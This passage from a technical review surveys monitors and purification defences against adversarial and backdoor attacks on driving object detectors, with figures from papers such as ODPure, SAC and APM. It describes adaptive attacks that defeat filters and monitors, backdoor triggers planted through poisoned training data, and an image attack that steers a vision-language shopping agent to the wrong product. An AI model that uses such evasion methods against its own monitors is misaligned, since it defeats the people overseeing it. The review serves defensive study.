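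A simple count of detections can thus be informative in familiar surroundings and nearly useless elsewhere. Even the KITTI result may overstate how informative it is, because missing one object sharply lowers a single frame's mAP when the frame contains few objects, and lowers it to zero when the frame contains only one.

### Alarms for individual objects

Other monitors follow individual objects, which avoids the problem of one pedestrian disappearing into an average. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, wrote short programs that check a model's output for implausible patterns. (This is Daniel Kang, not the Daye Kang of *Fluently Lying*.)

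For video, the software gives each new box an identifier and keeps it as long as the box persists. An assertion called "flicker" raises an alarm if an object vanishes and returns within a set time, and "appear" raises one if an object shows up only briefly. A third, "multibox", checks for three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily. The software can also check whether an object's label changes from frame to frame.

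Kang and colleagues ran the three assertions on the output of an SSD detector on video of a street at night, then inspected 50 randomly chosen alarms of each kind. The detector had made a real error in 96% of the flicker alarms, 88% of the appear alarms and all of the multibox alarms. Some of the errors involved boxes with higher confidence than 94% of all boxes, so a monitor that flags low confidence would have missed them. The inspection measured the assertions' precision but not their recall, the share of errors they catch. The errors also arose naturally rather than from an adversarial attack.

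The flicker assertion only works if the detector sees the object in some frames. If an attack hides a pedestrian in every frame, no box ever disappears. Another of their assertions compares the camera model's boxes with those from LIDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. If the LIDAR model detects a vehicle where the camera model has no box, at least one of them is wrong. Of the alarms inspected, 98% were caused by real errors. An attack on the camera image does not alter the laser measurements, so this check should still work when the camera model never detects the object.

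*Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) measured recall using artificial errors. The researchers deleted objects and changed labels in the human annotations of the KITTI dataset, then ran their monitor on the result. It found 109 of the 112 deleted objects (97.3% recall) with 10 false alarms (91.6% precision), and every changed label with two false alarms. This test was easier than real operation because the annotations had no errors apart from the ones added. Real detectors routinely miss objects and misplace boxes, and a monitor has to distinguish an attack from these errors.

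A detector's internal activity can also reveal an object it missed. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) presents an alarm for traffic signs missed by an SSD detector. The alarm finds regions where the detector's internal activity is high but the detector has reported no sign. For each region, it takes the maximum activity in each of 4,640 channels, and a small network uses these values to classify whether the region contains a missed sign.

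Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would not have solved the problem. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 25% of signs in clear images from a Belgian dataset, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. To bring the miss rate in rain or fog back to 25%, it would have had to accept every candidate box.

With the alarm set to find 80% of the missed signs, about 90% of its warnings were correct in clear images, 89% in rain and 76.5% in fog. On a German dataset not used for training, the figures were 91%, 83% and 79%. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the detector could search the region again after an alarm, and that the car could hand control to a human if alarms become frequent.

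The 80% includes only missed signs that left a region of high activity. If a sign left none, the alarm had nothing to classify and the sign did not count as a failure. An attacker who knows about the alarm could therefore try to reduce the internal activity as well as the final score. Rahman and colleagues tested the alarm in bad weather but not under attack. Of the monitors described here, theirs depends most directly on suppression because it looks only for objects that the detector has missed, so it cannot detect a wrong label or a false box.

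### Predicting accuracy from inside the detector

A monitor can also try to estimate mAP, which any form of failure can lower. The true mAP is unknown on the road because the images are not annotated, so the trained alarm in the per-frame study uses activity in the detector's last convolutional layer to predict whether mAP is unusually low. Its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 when the detector was trained on the same dataset that the test images came from, and 0.59 to 0.86 when it was not.

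Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub argue in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) that a small change in viewpoint can shift a single frame's mAP considerably and cause false alarms. They therefore trained a second network to predict the mAP over ten frames from features at several depths of the detector. The network places mAP in one of five ranges, each 0.2 wide, and a prediction below 0.4 raises an alarm.

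Across three driving datasets and two detectors, the network's AUROC was 0.86 to 0.93. With false alarms on 5% of the good windows, it caught 88% to 95% of the bad ones. Rahman and colleagues compared it with a classifier that used only the confidence, overlap and size of the reported boxes. That classifier had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65 and caught at most 21% of the bad windows, so these box statistics were weak predictors of whether the boxes were right.

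A 5% false alarm rate would still be too high for emergency braking. The failures were again natural, such as those caused by moving a detector to unfamiliar streets. This kind of monitor can raise an alarm even when the number of boxes does not fall, but it relies on features from the same network that the attacker is manipulating. Ferreira and colleagues warn that adversarial inputs are likely to fool monitors that were not designed for attacks.

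### Comparing two vision tasks

Researchers have tested consistency checks against more than object-hiding attacks. *Connecting the Dots* (2020), which looks for objects that do not fit their context, treats hiding objects, making objects appear and mislabelling objects as separate threats.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with an instance segmentation network, which outlines the pixels of each object. A box and an outline match if they have the same label and overlap sufficiently, for example with an IoU above 0.5. If the detector reports $N_{\mathrm{det}}$ objects, the segmentation network reports $N_{\mathrm{seg}}$, and $M$ of them match, their consistency score simplifies to

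$$C=\frac{2M}{N_{\mathrm{det}}+N_{\mathrm{seg}}}$$

If both networks report the same 12 objects, $C$ is 1. If an attack moves all 12 of the detector's boxes to empty parts of the image, the count is still 12 but $C$ falls to 0. Changing all 12 labels has the same effect. The score can reveal these failures, which a count monitor misses, as long as the attack does not affect both networks in the same way.

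The researchers attacked six detectors and five segmentation networks with PGD on 1,000 driving images, using an ℓ∞ budget of 16. All 30 possible pairs distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999. The best pairs had similar architectures. In these pairs, an attack on one network also damaged the other but caused different errors in each, so their outputs disagreed.

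The attack made the networks misclassify and misplace objects, without specifically lowering confidence. It reduced the mAP of an ordinary Faster R-CNN from 30.2 to 0.18, causing many false boxes and missed objects. On the same attacked images, this detector reported far more riders and motorcycles than a related segmentation network did. Chen and colleagues do not give the change from the clean count, so it is unclear whether the total rose or fell. Like Zhang and Wang's attack on SSD, however, this untargeted attack produced false boxes in a conventional detector.

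Chen and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks on one pair of networks:

| Target of the attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation network | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both, while making their outputs agree | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The last attack left both networks almost useless, but they agreed with each other about half the time (a score of 0.52). The AUROC was still 0.95 because clean images usually score much higher. This is good evidence that the check works even against an attacker who knows about it, though a better attack might bring the outputs closer together. AUROC also doesn't show how many false alarms a car would have to accept to catch most attacks.

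An attack that hides one pedestrian is hard to detect even with this method. If the detector reports 11 objects and the segmentation network reports those 11 plus the pedestrian, $C$ is 22/23 = 0.96, which is above the clean-image average of 0.91. Raising an alarm for every unmatched object would trigger alarms in most ordinary frames, because a score of 0.91 corresponds to about one mismatch in a scene with 12 objects.

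## Filtering the whole image: feature squeezing, JPEG compression and generative restoration

Input purification tries to repair the image before detection so that the system can keep running, whereas a monitor can only raise an alarm. Some purifiers look for an adversarial patch and remove it, while others filter the whole image. Whole-image filters were first tested on classifiers.

### Fewer colours and smoother images

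Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observed in *Feature Squeezing* that images contain far more detail than a network needs, which gives an attacker room to hide changes. They removed the surplus detail with two kinds of filter. Kang and Baek cite their work for input purification.

One kind reduces the number of colour levels. If $x$ is a colour value between 0 and 1 and $b$ is the number of bits to keep, the filtered value is

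$$x'=\frac{\mathrm{round}\left((2^{b}-1)\,x\right)}{2^{b}-1}$$

An ordinary image has 8 bits per colour value, or 256 levels. Reducing this to one bit rounds every value to 0 or 1, which works well on scans of handwritten digits because most of their pixels are close to black or white. If a pixel's value is below 0.2 or above 0.8, a change of 0.3 cannot push it across the cut-off at 0.5, so the rounding removes the change completely.

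Photographs contain many intermediate values. Reducing them to four bits leaves 16 levels, spaced 17 steps apart on the 0-to-255 scale. If an attacker raises every value by 8 steps, 9 of every 17 possible values still round to the same level, and the other 8 move up to the next level, a change of 17 steps. The average change is still 8 steps, so the filter makes the perturbation more irregular but not smaller. This can be enough to weaken the attack, because a perturbation's effect depends on its pattern.

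The other kind of filter smooths the image. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. If one pixel in a three-by-three window is bright white and the other eight are grey, the white pixel disappears. The median filter therefore works best against attacks that make large changes to a few pixels. Non-local smoothing searches a larger area for similar patches and averages them.

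To get an alarm, Xu and colleagues run the classifier on the original image and on each filtered version. The classifier's output $g(x)$ is a list of probabilities, one per class. With filters $f_1, f_2, \dots$, the alarm score is the largest difference between the outputs:

$$s(x)=\max_k \left\lVert g(x)-g(f_k(x))\right\rVert_1$$

The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so the score runs from 0 to 2. Suppose the classifier gives an attacked stop sign a probability of 0.9 for "speed limit" and 0.1 for "stop", but gives the filtered image 0.2 and 0.8. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Xu and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of clean images exceed it. For their largest photographs the threshold was 1.21, so this image would trigger the alarm.

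The tests of the alarm used up to 11 attacks, with 100 starting images per attack. The table gives the share of successful attacks that the alarm caught, and lists two gradient attacks separately. One is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and the other is its repeated version, which is PGD without a random starting point.

| Images | All attacks | One-step attack | Repeated attack |
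| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.2% | 100% | 97.9% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 84.5% | 20.8% | 55.0% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 85.9% | 43.4% | 64.4% |

The overall rates for photographs are high partly because most of the attacks search for the smallest change that fools the network, and a slight disturbance can undo a change that small. The alarm did much worse against the repeated attack, which is closely related to PGD.

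The filters also restored many correct labels. Across all attacks on the larger photographs, a two-by-two median filter raised accuracy from 2.8% to 68.1%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 69.7% to 65.4%. Against the repeated gradient attack, accuracy with the same filter reached only 28%.

These tests all used classifiers, and the only failure was a wrong label, so Kang and Baek's claim about suppression is wrong for this work too. The alarm also does not depend on suppression, because it responds to a change in the output, not a drop in the number of objects.

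### From one label to a list of boxes

The same idea can work for a detector if the software matches the boxes from the original image to those from the filtered one. If the filter undoes the attack, the two sets of boxes will differ because a hidden pedestrian reappears, a false one vanishes or a wrong label changes. But filtering can also push borderline boxes across the confidence threshold in a clean image, which would cause false alarms.

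*Connecting the Dots* tests feature squeezing against three kinds of attack on a Faster R-CNN. Some attacks alter pixels imperceptibly, and others add digital imitations of stickers. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing attacked regions from clean ones on two standard datasets. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Failure | VOC, pixel changes | VOC, stickers | COCO, pixel changes | COCO, stickers |
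| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mislabelling | 0.724 | 0.779 | 0.681 | 0.699 |
| Suppression | 0.620 | 0.661 | 0.682 | 0.687 |
| False boxes | 0.597 | 0.653 | 0.578 | 0.540 |

Feature squeezing did worst on false boxes in every column, and in three of the four it did better on mislabelling than on suppression. One would expect the opposite from a defence that depends on objects disappearing. But these differences matter less than how low all its scores were. The context-based method the researchers proposed scored between 0.869 and 0.989.

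In a further test with 1,000 mislabelled stop signs, feature squeezing found 3% of them at a false alarm rate of 5%, and 8% at a rate of 10%. Flagging images at random would have found 5% and 10%, respectively.

These results may understate what the method can do. The researchers cut out the regions that human annotators had marked and gave them to a separate classifier, with and without filtering, instead of filtering the detector's input. The attack targeted Faster R-CNN, so the separate classifier may often have classified the regions correctly both times, leaving no difference to detect.

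### What JPEG compression removes

JPEG compression is an attractive filter because it is fast and already part of most image software. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength $c$ of each pattern to a multiple of a step size $q$:

$$c'=q\cdot\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{c}{q}\right)$$

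Suppose $q$ is 40 and a pattern in the clean image has a strength of 90, which rounds to 80. If the attack raises the strength to 98, it still rounds to 80, so compression removes the change. If the attack raises it to 102, it rounds to 120, and compression enlarges the change from 12 to 40. A lower quality setting uses larger steps, which remove more perturbations but also more of the image.

Rounding explains only part of the benefit. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculated the share of the patterns in each attacked image that should return to their clean values after compression. This share correlated weakly with correct answers, at 0.19 for photographs containing text and 0.26 for web pages.

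Even heavy compression may leave much of an attack intact. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier classifier experiment in which JPEG at quality 10 out of 100 undid at most 30% of successful one-step attacks with a budget of 16.

Small objects are the most vulnerable to compression. A pedestrian of 16 by 32 pixels covers about eight JPEG blocks, compared with 800 for one ten times as tall and wide. The fine patterns that JPEG discards may be all that distinguishes the smaller pedestrian from a post. A classifier test with one large object per image does not measure this loss.

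Kang and Baek tested ten filters on their spiking detector under attack. JPEG compression gave the best mAP, 0.249, which was less than half the detector's score on clean images.

### Adding noise and regenerating the image

Diffusion purification replaces the fine detail of an image. A diffusion model is a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in steps. The purifier first adds random noise $z$ to the image $x$:

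$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. The model then removes the noise and fills in the lost detail using patterns learned from ordinary images. The noise masks a small perturbation, and the model is unlikely to recreate it. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, while too much can erase a distant pedestrian or turn it into something else.

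Many diffusion models work at a fixed resolution, so some purifiers first shrink the image to 256 by 256 pixels. Lin and colleagues measured the effect on clean photographs in which an AI model had to read text. With one purifier, shrinking the photographs lowered accuracy by 35.7 percentage points, compared with 4.0 points when the purifier worked through the full-size image in overlapping tiles. A similar loss is likely for small objects. Shrinking an image from 960 pixels wide to 256 reduces a pedestrian 30 pixels wide to 8 pixels.

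Purification in tiles is slow. On web-page images of 960 by 540 pixels, a purifier with four denoising steps took 1.05 seconds to regenerate each copy, and its 200-step version took 45.6 seconds. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 14 metres in 1.05 seconds, which is nearly its braking distance.

### When the attacker knows about the filter

Filters lose much of their effect when the attacker takes them into account. The attacker can treat the filter and the network as one system and look for changes to the image that still fool the network after filtering. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that their alarm needed further testing against such attackers and advised against relying on a single filter.

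Lin and colleagues measured the loss on a different task from object detection. They gave images of shop pages to an AI agent built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. Each page had five product photographs, and the agent had to choose the product named at the top. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product to make the agent choose it, with an ℓ∞ budget of 64, which makes the changes clearly visible. In the table, clean cost is the loss of accuracy on unattacked pages, and robust accuracy is the share of the 60 attacked pages on which the agent still chose correctly.

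| Filter | Clean cost (points) | Robust accuracy, attacker unaware of filter | Robust accuracy, attacker aware of filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Diffusion, two noise levels | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion, two levels with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

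The adaptive attack cut JPEG's robust accuracy by about four fifths. The diffusion purifiers kept more of theirs, but their scores under adaptive attack are upper limits on their robustness. Diffusion adds new random noise each time, which makes the best attack harder to find, so a better search could lower the scores further. Lin and colleagues note that stronger attacks on classifiers had already reduced the robustness reported for diffusion purification.

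An attacker can weaken a filter without knowing exactly which one is used. In a separate test with a budget of 8, JPEG at quality 20 gave a robust accuracy of 70.6% when the attacker had prepared only for milder compression, and 58.5% when the attacker had prepared for a wider range of settings.

In the shop test, the attack makes the agent choose the wrong product while all five products remain on the page. Neither the attack's success nor the filter's benefit depends on a product disappearing, so the percentages may not hold for detectors.

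### Restoring images with planted triggers

Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, tested a purifier on object detectors under backdoor attack and scored three forms of failure separately. In a backdoor attack, the attacker contaminates the training data so that the detector works normally until an image contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Unlike a PGD attack, this changes the detector itself before deployment.

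ODPure processes each image in four steps:

1. It makes 45 damaged copies, using 15 kinds of damage such as blur, noise and artificial snow at three strengths each.
2. A diffusion-based restoration model repairs every copy.
3. The detector runs on all 45 repaired copies.
4. The software groups boxes of the same class that lie close together, discards boxes without enough close neighbours, and keeps the highest-scoring box from each group.

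For boxes $i$ and $j$, the distance used in the grouping is

$$D_{ij}=1-\mathrm{IoU}_{ij}+d_{ij}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between their centres, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Boxes are neighbours if $D_{ij}$ is at most 0.5, which requires an IoU of at least 0.5. A group needs at least ten boxes.

The method assumes that real objects survive most kinds of damage, while the trigger survives only a few. It applies whether the attack hides objects or adds false ones, because a hidden pedestrian returns if the detector finds it in enough copies and a false one vanishes if it appears in too few. The minimum of ten is low, though. If the detector gives one box per copy, a false object that appears in only 22% of the copies can stay in the output. Because the software groups each class separately, a car labelled "person" in ten copies and "car" in the other 35 could keep a box for each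 label.

Zeng and colleagues tested YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on two datasets. The table gives the range of attack success across the four detector-dataset combinations, before and after purification.

| Failure | Chessboard trigger | Ball-shaped sticker | Solid white square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mislabelling | 88–95% → 2–17% | 91–96% → 20–46% | 82–95% → 53–73% |
| Disappearance | 69–100% → 19–28% | 58–100% → 18–35% | 50–96% → 24–56% |
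| False boxes | 65–100% → 0% | 97–100% → 7–29% | 74–93% → 37–57% |

With the chessboard trigger, ODPure removed every false box and worked least reliably on disappearance. The chessboard measured 15 by 15 pixels in the tests of false boxes and 29 by 29 in the others, so these results do not establish that disappearance is the hardest failure to repair. With the sticker and the white square, which measured 15 by 15 in every test, mislabelling had the highest maximum attack success rate after purification.

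Zeng and colleagues chose the sticker and the white square to challenge their own defence. A plain white area has no fine texture for blur or noise to disrupt, so the restoration model can preserve it as part of the scene. The effect is clearest for false boxes, where the trigger size stayed the same. After purification, the chessboard never succeeded, while the white square still succeeded in 37% to 57% of cases. The text of *ODPure* gives the reduction for solid-colour triggers as over 60%, but the largest relative reduction in the detailed results is 56%. The attacker did not optimise these triggers against the complete purifier, so a stronger adaptive attack might do better.

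Separate scores are necessary because mAP can barely change even when a disappearance attack succeeds. On one dataset, the disappearance attack succeeded in 96.5% of cases on YOLOv5, yet mAP fell only from 72.0% to 71.6%. The mislabelling attack cut mAP from 76.4% to 8.2%, and purification raised it to 80.5%.

ODPure also reports a comparison with ZIP, a purifier designed for classifiers. Against the mislabelling attack on YOLOv5, ZIP reduced attack success to 2.8%, almost as low as ODPure's 1.5%. But it left mAP at 30.6%, compared with 52.0% for ODPure, because removing the trigger's effect also impaired the detection of ordinary objects.

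Most of ODPure's benefit depends on restoration. Without that step, the disappearance attack on YOLOv5 succeeded 88.2% of the time on one dataset and 94.5% on the other, compared with 20.8% and 25.4% with the full method. Restoration also takes up nearly all of ODPure's running time of about 15 seconds per image, which restricts it to uses such as checking stored images or auditing a detector offline.

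## Finding and removing adversarial patches

Whole-image filters degrade every part of a picture, including the parts the attacker never touched. An adversarial patch covers only one region, so a defence that can find this region can leave the other pixels alone. Most patch defences follow the same steps:

1. Find the pixels that probably belong to a patch and record them in a mask, a map that separates the patch from the rest of the image.
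2. Paint the marked region black or grey, or fill it in from the surrounding pixels.
3. Run the detector on the altered image.

Removing a patch eliminates the pattern designed to disrupt the network, but it does not restore what the patch covered. If the patch was on a pedestrian's chest, the detector still has to recognise the pedestrian from the head and legs, with a black square in between. Removal can also help with objects elsewhere in the picture, because detectors use the context around each object and a patch can disturb bounding boxes some distance away.

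### Sharp edges and high entropy

Local gradient smoothing (LGS), which Naseer and colleagues developed for classifiers in 2019, relies on the abrupt colour changes in a typical patch. It darkens each pixel according to how sharply the image changes around it:

$$\hat{x}=x\odot(1-\lambda\,g(x))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $g(x)$ is the size of the local change on a scale from 0 to 1, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $g(x)$ is 0.8 at a pixel, that pixel keeps 20% of its brightness. This gradient measures change within the image, whereas the gradient in PGD measures how each pixel affects the loss.

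Jedi, another defence, uses entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values in a small window are. If $p_i$ is the share of pixels with brightness level $i$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) describes Jedi as marking areas of unusually high entropy, discarding scattered ones, and using a trained network to complete the shape of the patch. A window of one colour has an entropy of 0, while a window with equal numbers of all 256 levels has 8 bits. A black-and-white chessboard has only 1 bit, despite its very sharp edges.

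An attacker who knows the rule can try to make a patch that does not trigger it. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) warned that simple white-box attackers easily broke most defences that preprocess the image. They tested LGS and digital watermarking, the second of which blacks out areas where the classifier's loss is unusually sensitive to the pixels. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on attacked photographs.

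| Patch size (pixels) | LGS, attacker ignores it | LGS, attacker accounts for it | Watermarking, attacker ignores it | Watermarking, attacker accounts for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The attack succeeded even though the attacker could place the patch only in a corner of the image. As in other classifier tests, the only possible failure was a wrong label, so the experiment could not show how such an attack affects a detector's list of boxes.

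### Segment and Complete

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) replaced the fixed rule with a segmenter, a network that estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. Its defence, SAC, also uses the known shape of the patch to correct the segmenter's mask.

To train the segmenter, they first attacked a Faster R-CNN to produce 55,000 images, each with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels. The segmenter learned to reproduce the true mask $M$, in which patch pixels are 1 and all others 0. Its loss adds up the error over all pixels:

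$$\mathcal{L}(\hat M,M)=-\sum_{i,j}\left[M_{ij}\log\hat M_{ij}+(1-M_{ij})\log(1-\hat M_{ij})\right]$$

A patch pixel adds 0.11 to the loss if the segmenter gives it a probability $\hat M_{ij}$ of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1.

A segmenter trained this way is itself a network that an attacker can fool. Liu and colleagues therefore continued with what they call self adversarial training. They used PGD to make patches that maximise the segmenter's own loss, then trained the segmenter $S_\theta$ on a mixture of clean images $x$ and images $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ with these patches:

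$$\min_\theta\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(S_\theta(x),M)\right]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(S_\theta(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),M)\right]$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.3, the attacked images carry 70% of the weight. The training program places each patch, so the true mask is available without human labels. This stage does not use the object detector, so it is faster and the same segmenter can protect different detectors.

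The next step, shape completion, repairs gaps in the mask. Suppose the patch is a square with sides of $s$ pixels. The Hamming distance $d_H$ between two masks is the number of pixels in which they differ. SAC considers every possible position of the square and covers all squares that satisfy

$$\frac{d_H(\hat M,M_{\mathrm{square}})}{s^2}\le\gamma$$

If the true patch is one of these squares, the final mask is guaranteed to cover it completely. For example, suppose the patch is 100 by 100 pixels and the limit $\gamma$ is 0.3. If the segmenter misses 2,000 of the 10,000 patch pixels and wrongly marks 500 others, the distance is 2,500 / 10,000 = 0.25, which is below the limit, so SAC removes the whole patch.

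The guarantee requires SAC to remove some clean pixels. Even if the segmenter's mask is perfect, a 100 × 100 square shifted 15 pixels sideways differs from it by 2 × 15 × 100 = 3,000 pixels, which is still within the limit. SAC therefore blacks out a margin of up to 15 pixels on each side of the patch.

In practice the patch size is unknown, so SAC tries several sizes, from 25 to 125 pixels on the COCO dataset. It starts with a low $\gamma$ and raises it only if no square qualifies. This search weakens the guarantee. If the segmenter marks only a 75-pixel square inside a 100-pixel patch, the smaller square matches perfectly and the search stops, leaving the edges of the patch in place.

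Liu and colleagues tested SAC on 1,000 COCO images, each with a patch at a random position. The adaptive attacker optimised the patch against the segmenter and the detector together. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for patches of 100 by 100 pixels.

| Defence | Clean images | Attacker ignores defence | Attacker accounts for defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
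| Smoothing of the whole image | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| LGS | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

The older methods lost nearly all their benefit under adaptive attack, so the warning from work on classifiers also applies to detectors. SAC lost only one point. Most of its robustness came from self adversarial training, which raised mAP under adaptive attack from 18.7 to 40.5, and shape completion added another 3.5 points. Shape completion mattered more on xView, a dataset of overhead images, where it raised mAP from 15.4 to 22.1.

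The attack on SAC maximised the detector's whole training loss rather than targeting one form of failure, and in the examples Liu and colleagues show, the patches both hid real objects and created false boxes. They also tested photographs of printed patches designed to make a detector report a particular object where the patch is. SAC reduced the attack's success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 of 138 photographs to three, which is too few for a precise estimate. But the patches in this test were designed only to create false boxes, which contradicts Kang and Baek's claim that developers validated purification only against suppression attacks.

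### Adversarial Pixel Masking

A mask network can also learn without being told where the patch is. Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, placed a network in front of an existing detector and trained it to reduce the detector's errors. (Ping-Han Chiang wrote this paper, and Ping-yeh Chiang the one from 2020.) Their method, APM, solves

$$\min_\xi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{p}\;L\big(f(x_p\odot g(x_p;\xi);\theta),\,y\big)\right]$$

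Here $x_p$ is the image with patch $p$, and $y$ is the correct set of boxes. The mask network $g$, with weights $\xi$, outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 removes the pixel and 1 keeps it. For each batch of images, the inner step searches for the most damaging patch, and the outer step adjusts the mask network. The detector $f$ has fixed weights $\theta$, so the mask network can reduce the loss only by removing the patch and keeping useful pixels.

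On COCO, a 30-step attack lowered the mAP of an undefended YOLOv3 from 52.3 to 26.1. With APM, the mAP was 52.0 on clean images and 46.8 under an attack that took the mask network into account. With LGS, it was 44.0 under an attack that did not account for the smoothing. When Ping-Han Chiang and colleagues made the patches smoother, the mAP fell to 39.5 with LGS but stayed above 46 with APM.

APM's results on INRIA, a dataset of pedestrians, look even better but are harder to interpret. Under a 100-step attack, APM scored 88.3, slightly more than its 87.8 on clean images. Every person carried a patch in the middle of the body, and the detector's weights could change during training, so the detector may have learned that a black square marks a person. Chiang and colleagues suspected a similar effect in ordinary adversarial training but ruled it out for APM, since the masked pixels are zero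 and do not activate the network. However, a black square still has visible edges, which the network could respond to. With the detector's weights fixed, the scores were still strong, at 83.0 on clean images and 82.0 under a 30-step attack.

All of these patches hid objects, so Kang and Baek's description fits how Chiang and colleagues validated APM. The method itself is not limited to such patches, since its loss also penalises false boxes and wrong labels. It could be trained against these errors by changing the attack in the inner step, but how well this works is untested. The masks sometimes caused the detector to report a person who was not there, and a test that counts only missed people would not record these false detections.

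### Eleven defences under the same attacks

Researchers had tested their defences with different attacks, patch sizes and positions, which made the results hard to compare. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun et al., ICCV 2025) tested 11 defences under the same conditions. It used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to produce 94 patches, and applied each patch to 1,000 images from INRIA and COCO. The resulting dataset has 94,000 images, compared with 1,011 and 9,266 in two earlier patch datasets.

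Nearly all the patches were meant to hide people, and each person in an image carried one. The attacker knew the detector but, in the main test, ignored the defence. Zheng and colleagues measured AP for the "person" class, attack success, running time and how closely each defence's mask matched the true patch.

The table compares the nine defences without formal certificates. The mean covers all hiding patches and detectors, and the worst case is the lowest score among them. The last column comes from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, which tests a patch designed to look like a person to YOLOv2. It measures how readily the detector reports the false person, so lower is better.

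| Defence | How it finds the patch | Clean AP | AP with hiding patches, mean | AP with hiding patches, worst case | AP for false people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 92.7 | 30.7 | – | 35.4 |
| NutNet | Poor reconstruction by a network trained on clean images | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.0 |
| PAD | Regions that do not fit their surroundings | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| NAPGuard | A separate detector for patches | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 | 1.0 |
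| LGS | Sharp colour changes | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 | 3.1 |
| Ad-YOLO | An extra "patch" class in a YOLO detector | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 | 35.1 |
| SAC | A trained segmenter | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 | 18.2 |
| Jedi | High entropy | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 | 19.3 |
| Z-Mask | Unusually strong activity inside the network | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| DIFFender | A diffusion model | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 | 6.7 |

LGS did much better than SAC in Zheng and colleagues' tests, although SAC did better in Liu and colleagues' study. This is partly because Zheng and colleagues modified LGS, using its gradient rule to find the patch and then filling the region as the other defences do. They also ran SAC with its original weights, which were trained on a different set of patches.

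The ranking also depends on the metric. NAPGuard's masks matched the true patches best, but NutNet, whose masks were only average, had the lowest attack success rate. An inaccurate mask can still remove enough of the patch to stop the attack. Even a mask that fits closely can leave the detector with too little of the person to recognise. Larger patches, for example, were easier to find, but the detector did worse after their removal. Some earlier studies had reported only how well a defence found patches, so Zheng and colleagues advise judging defences by the AP of the attacked objects.

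PAD is as accurate as NutNet on average but takes about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a car. It also did worse than many other defences on photographs of printed patches. Zheng and colleagues took 540 frames with a phone, using 30 patches at several distances, angles and light levels, and found that PAD often mistook people for patches and removed them, so the defence itself caused suppression.

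In a more restricted test, with one patch on YOLOv3, the certified defences DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker both scored about 69, compared with 87 for NutNet.

### False people and natural-looking patches

In the false-person test, a successful attack adds a box. NutNet and PAD removed every false person on all six detectors tested, and NAPGuard removed nearly all of them. These are also the three best defences against hiding. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the attacker's goal is not the main factor in how well a defence works. This makes sense because none of these methods relies on an object disappearing to find a patch.

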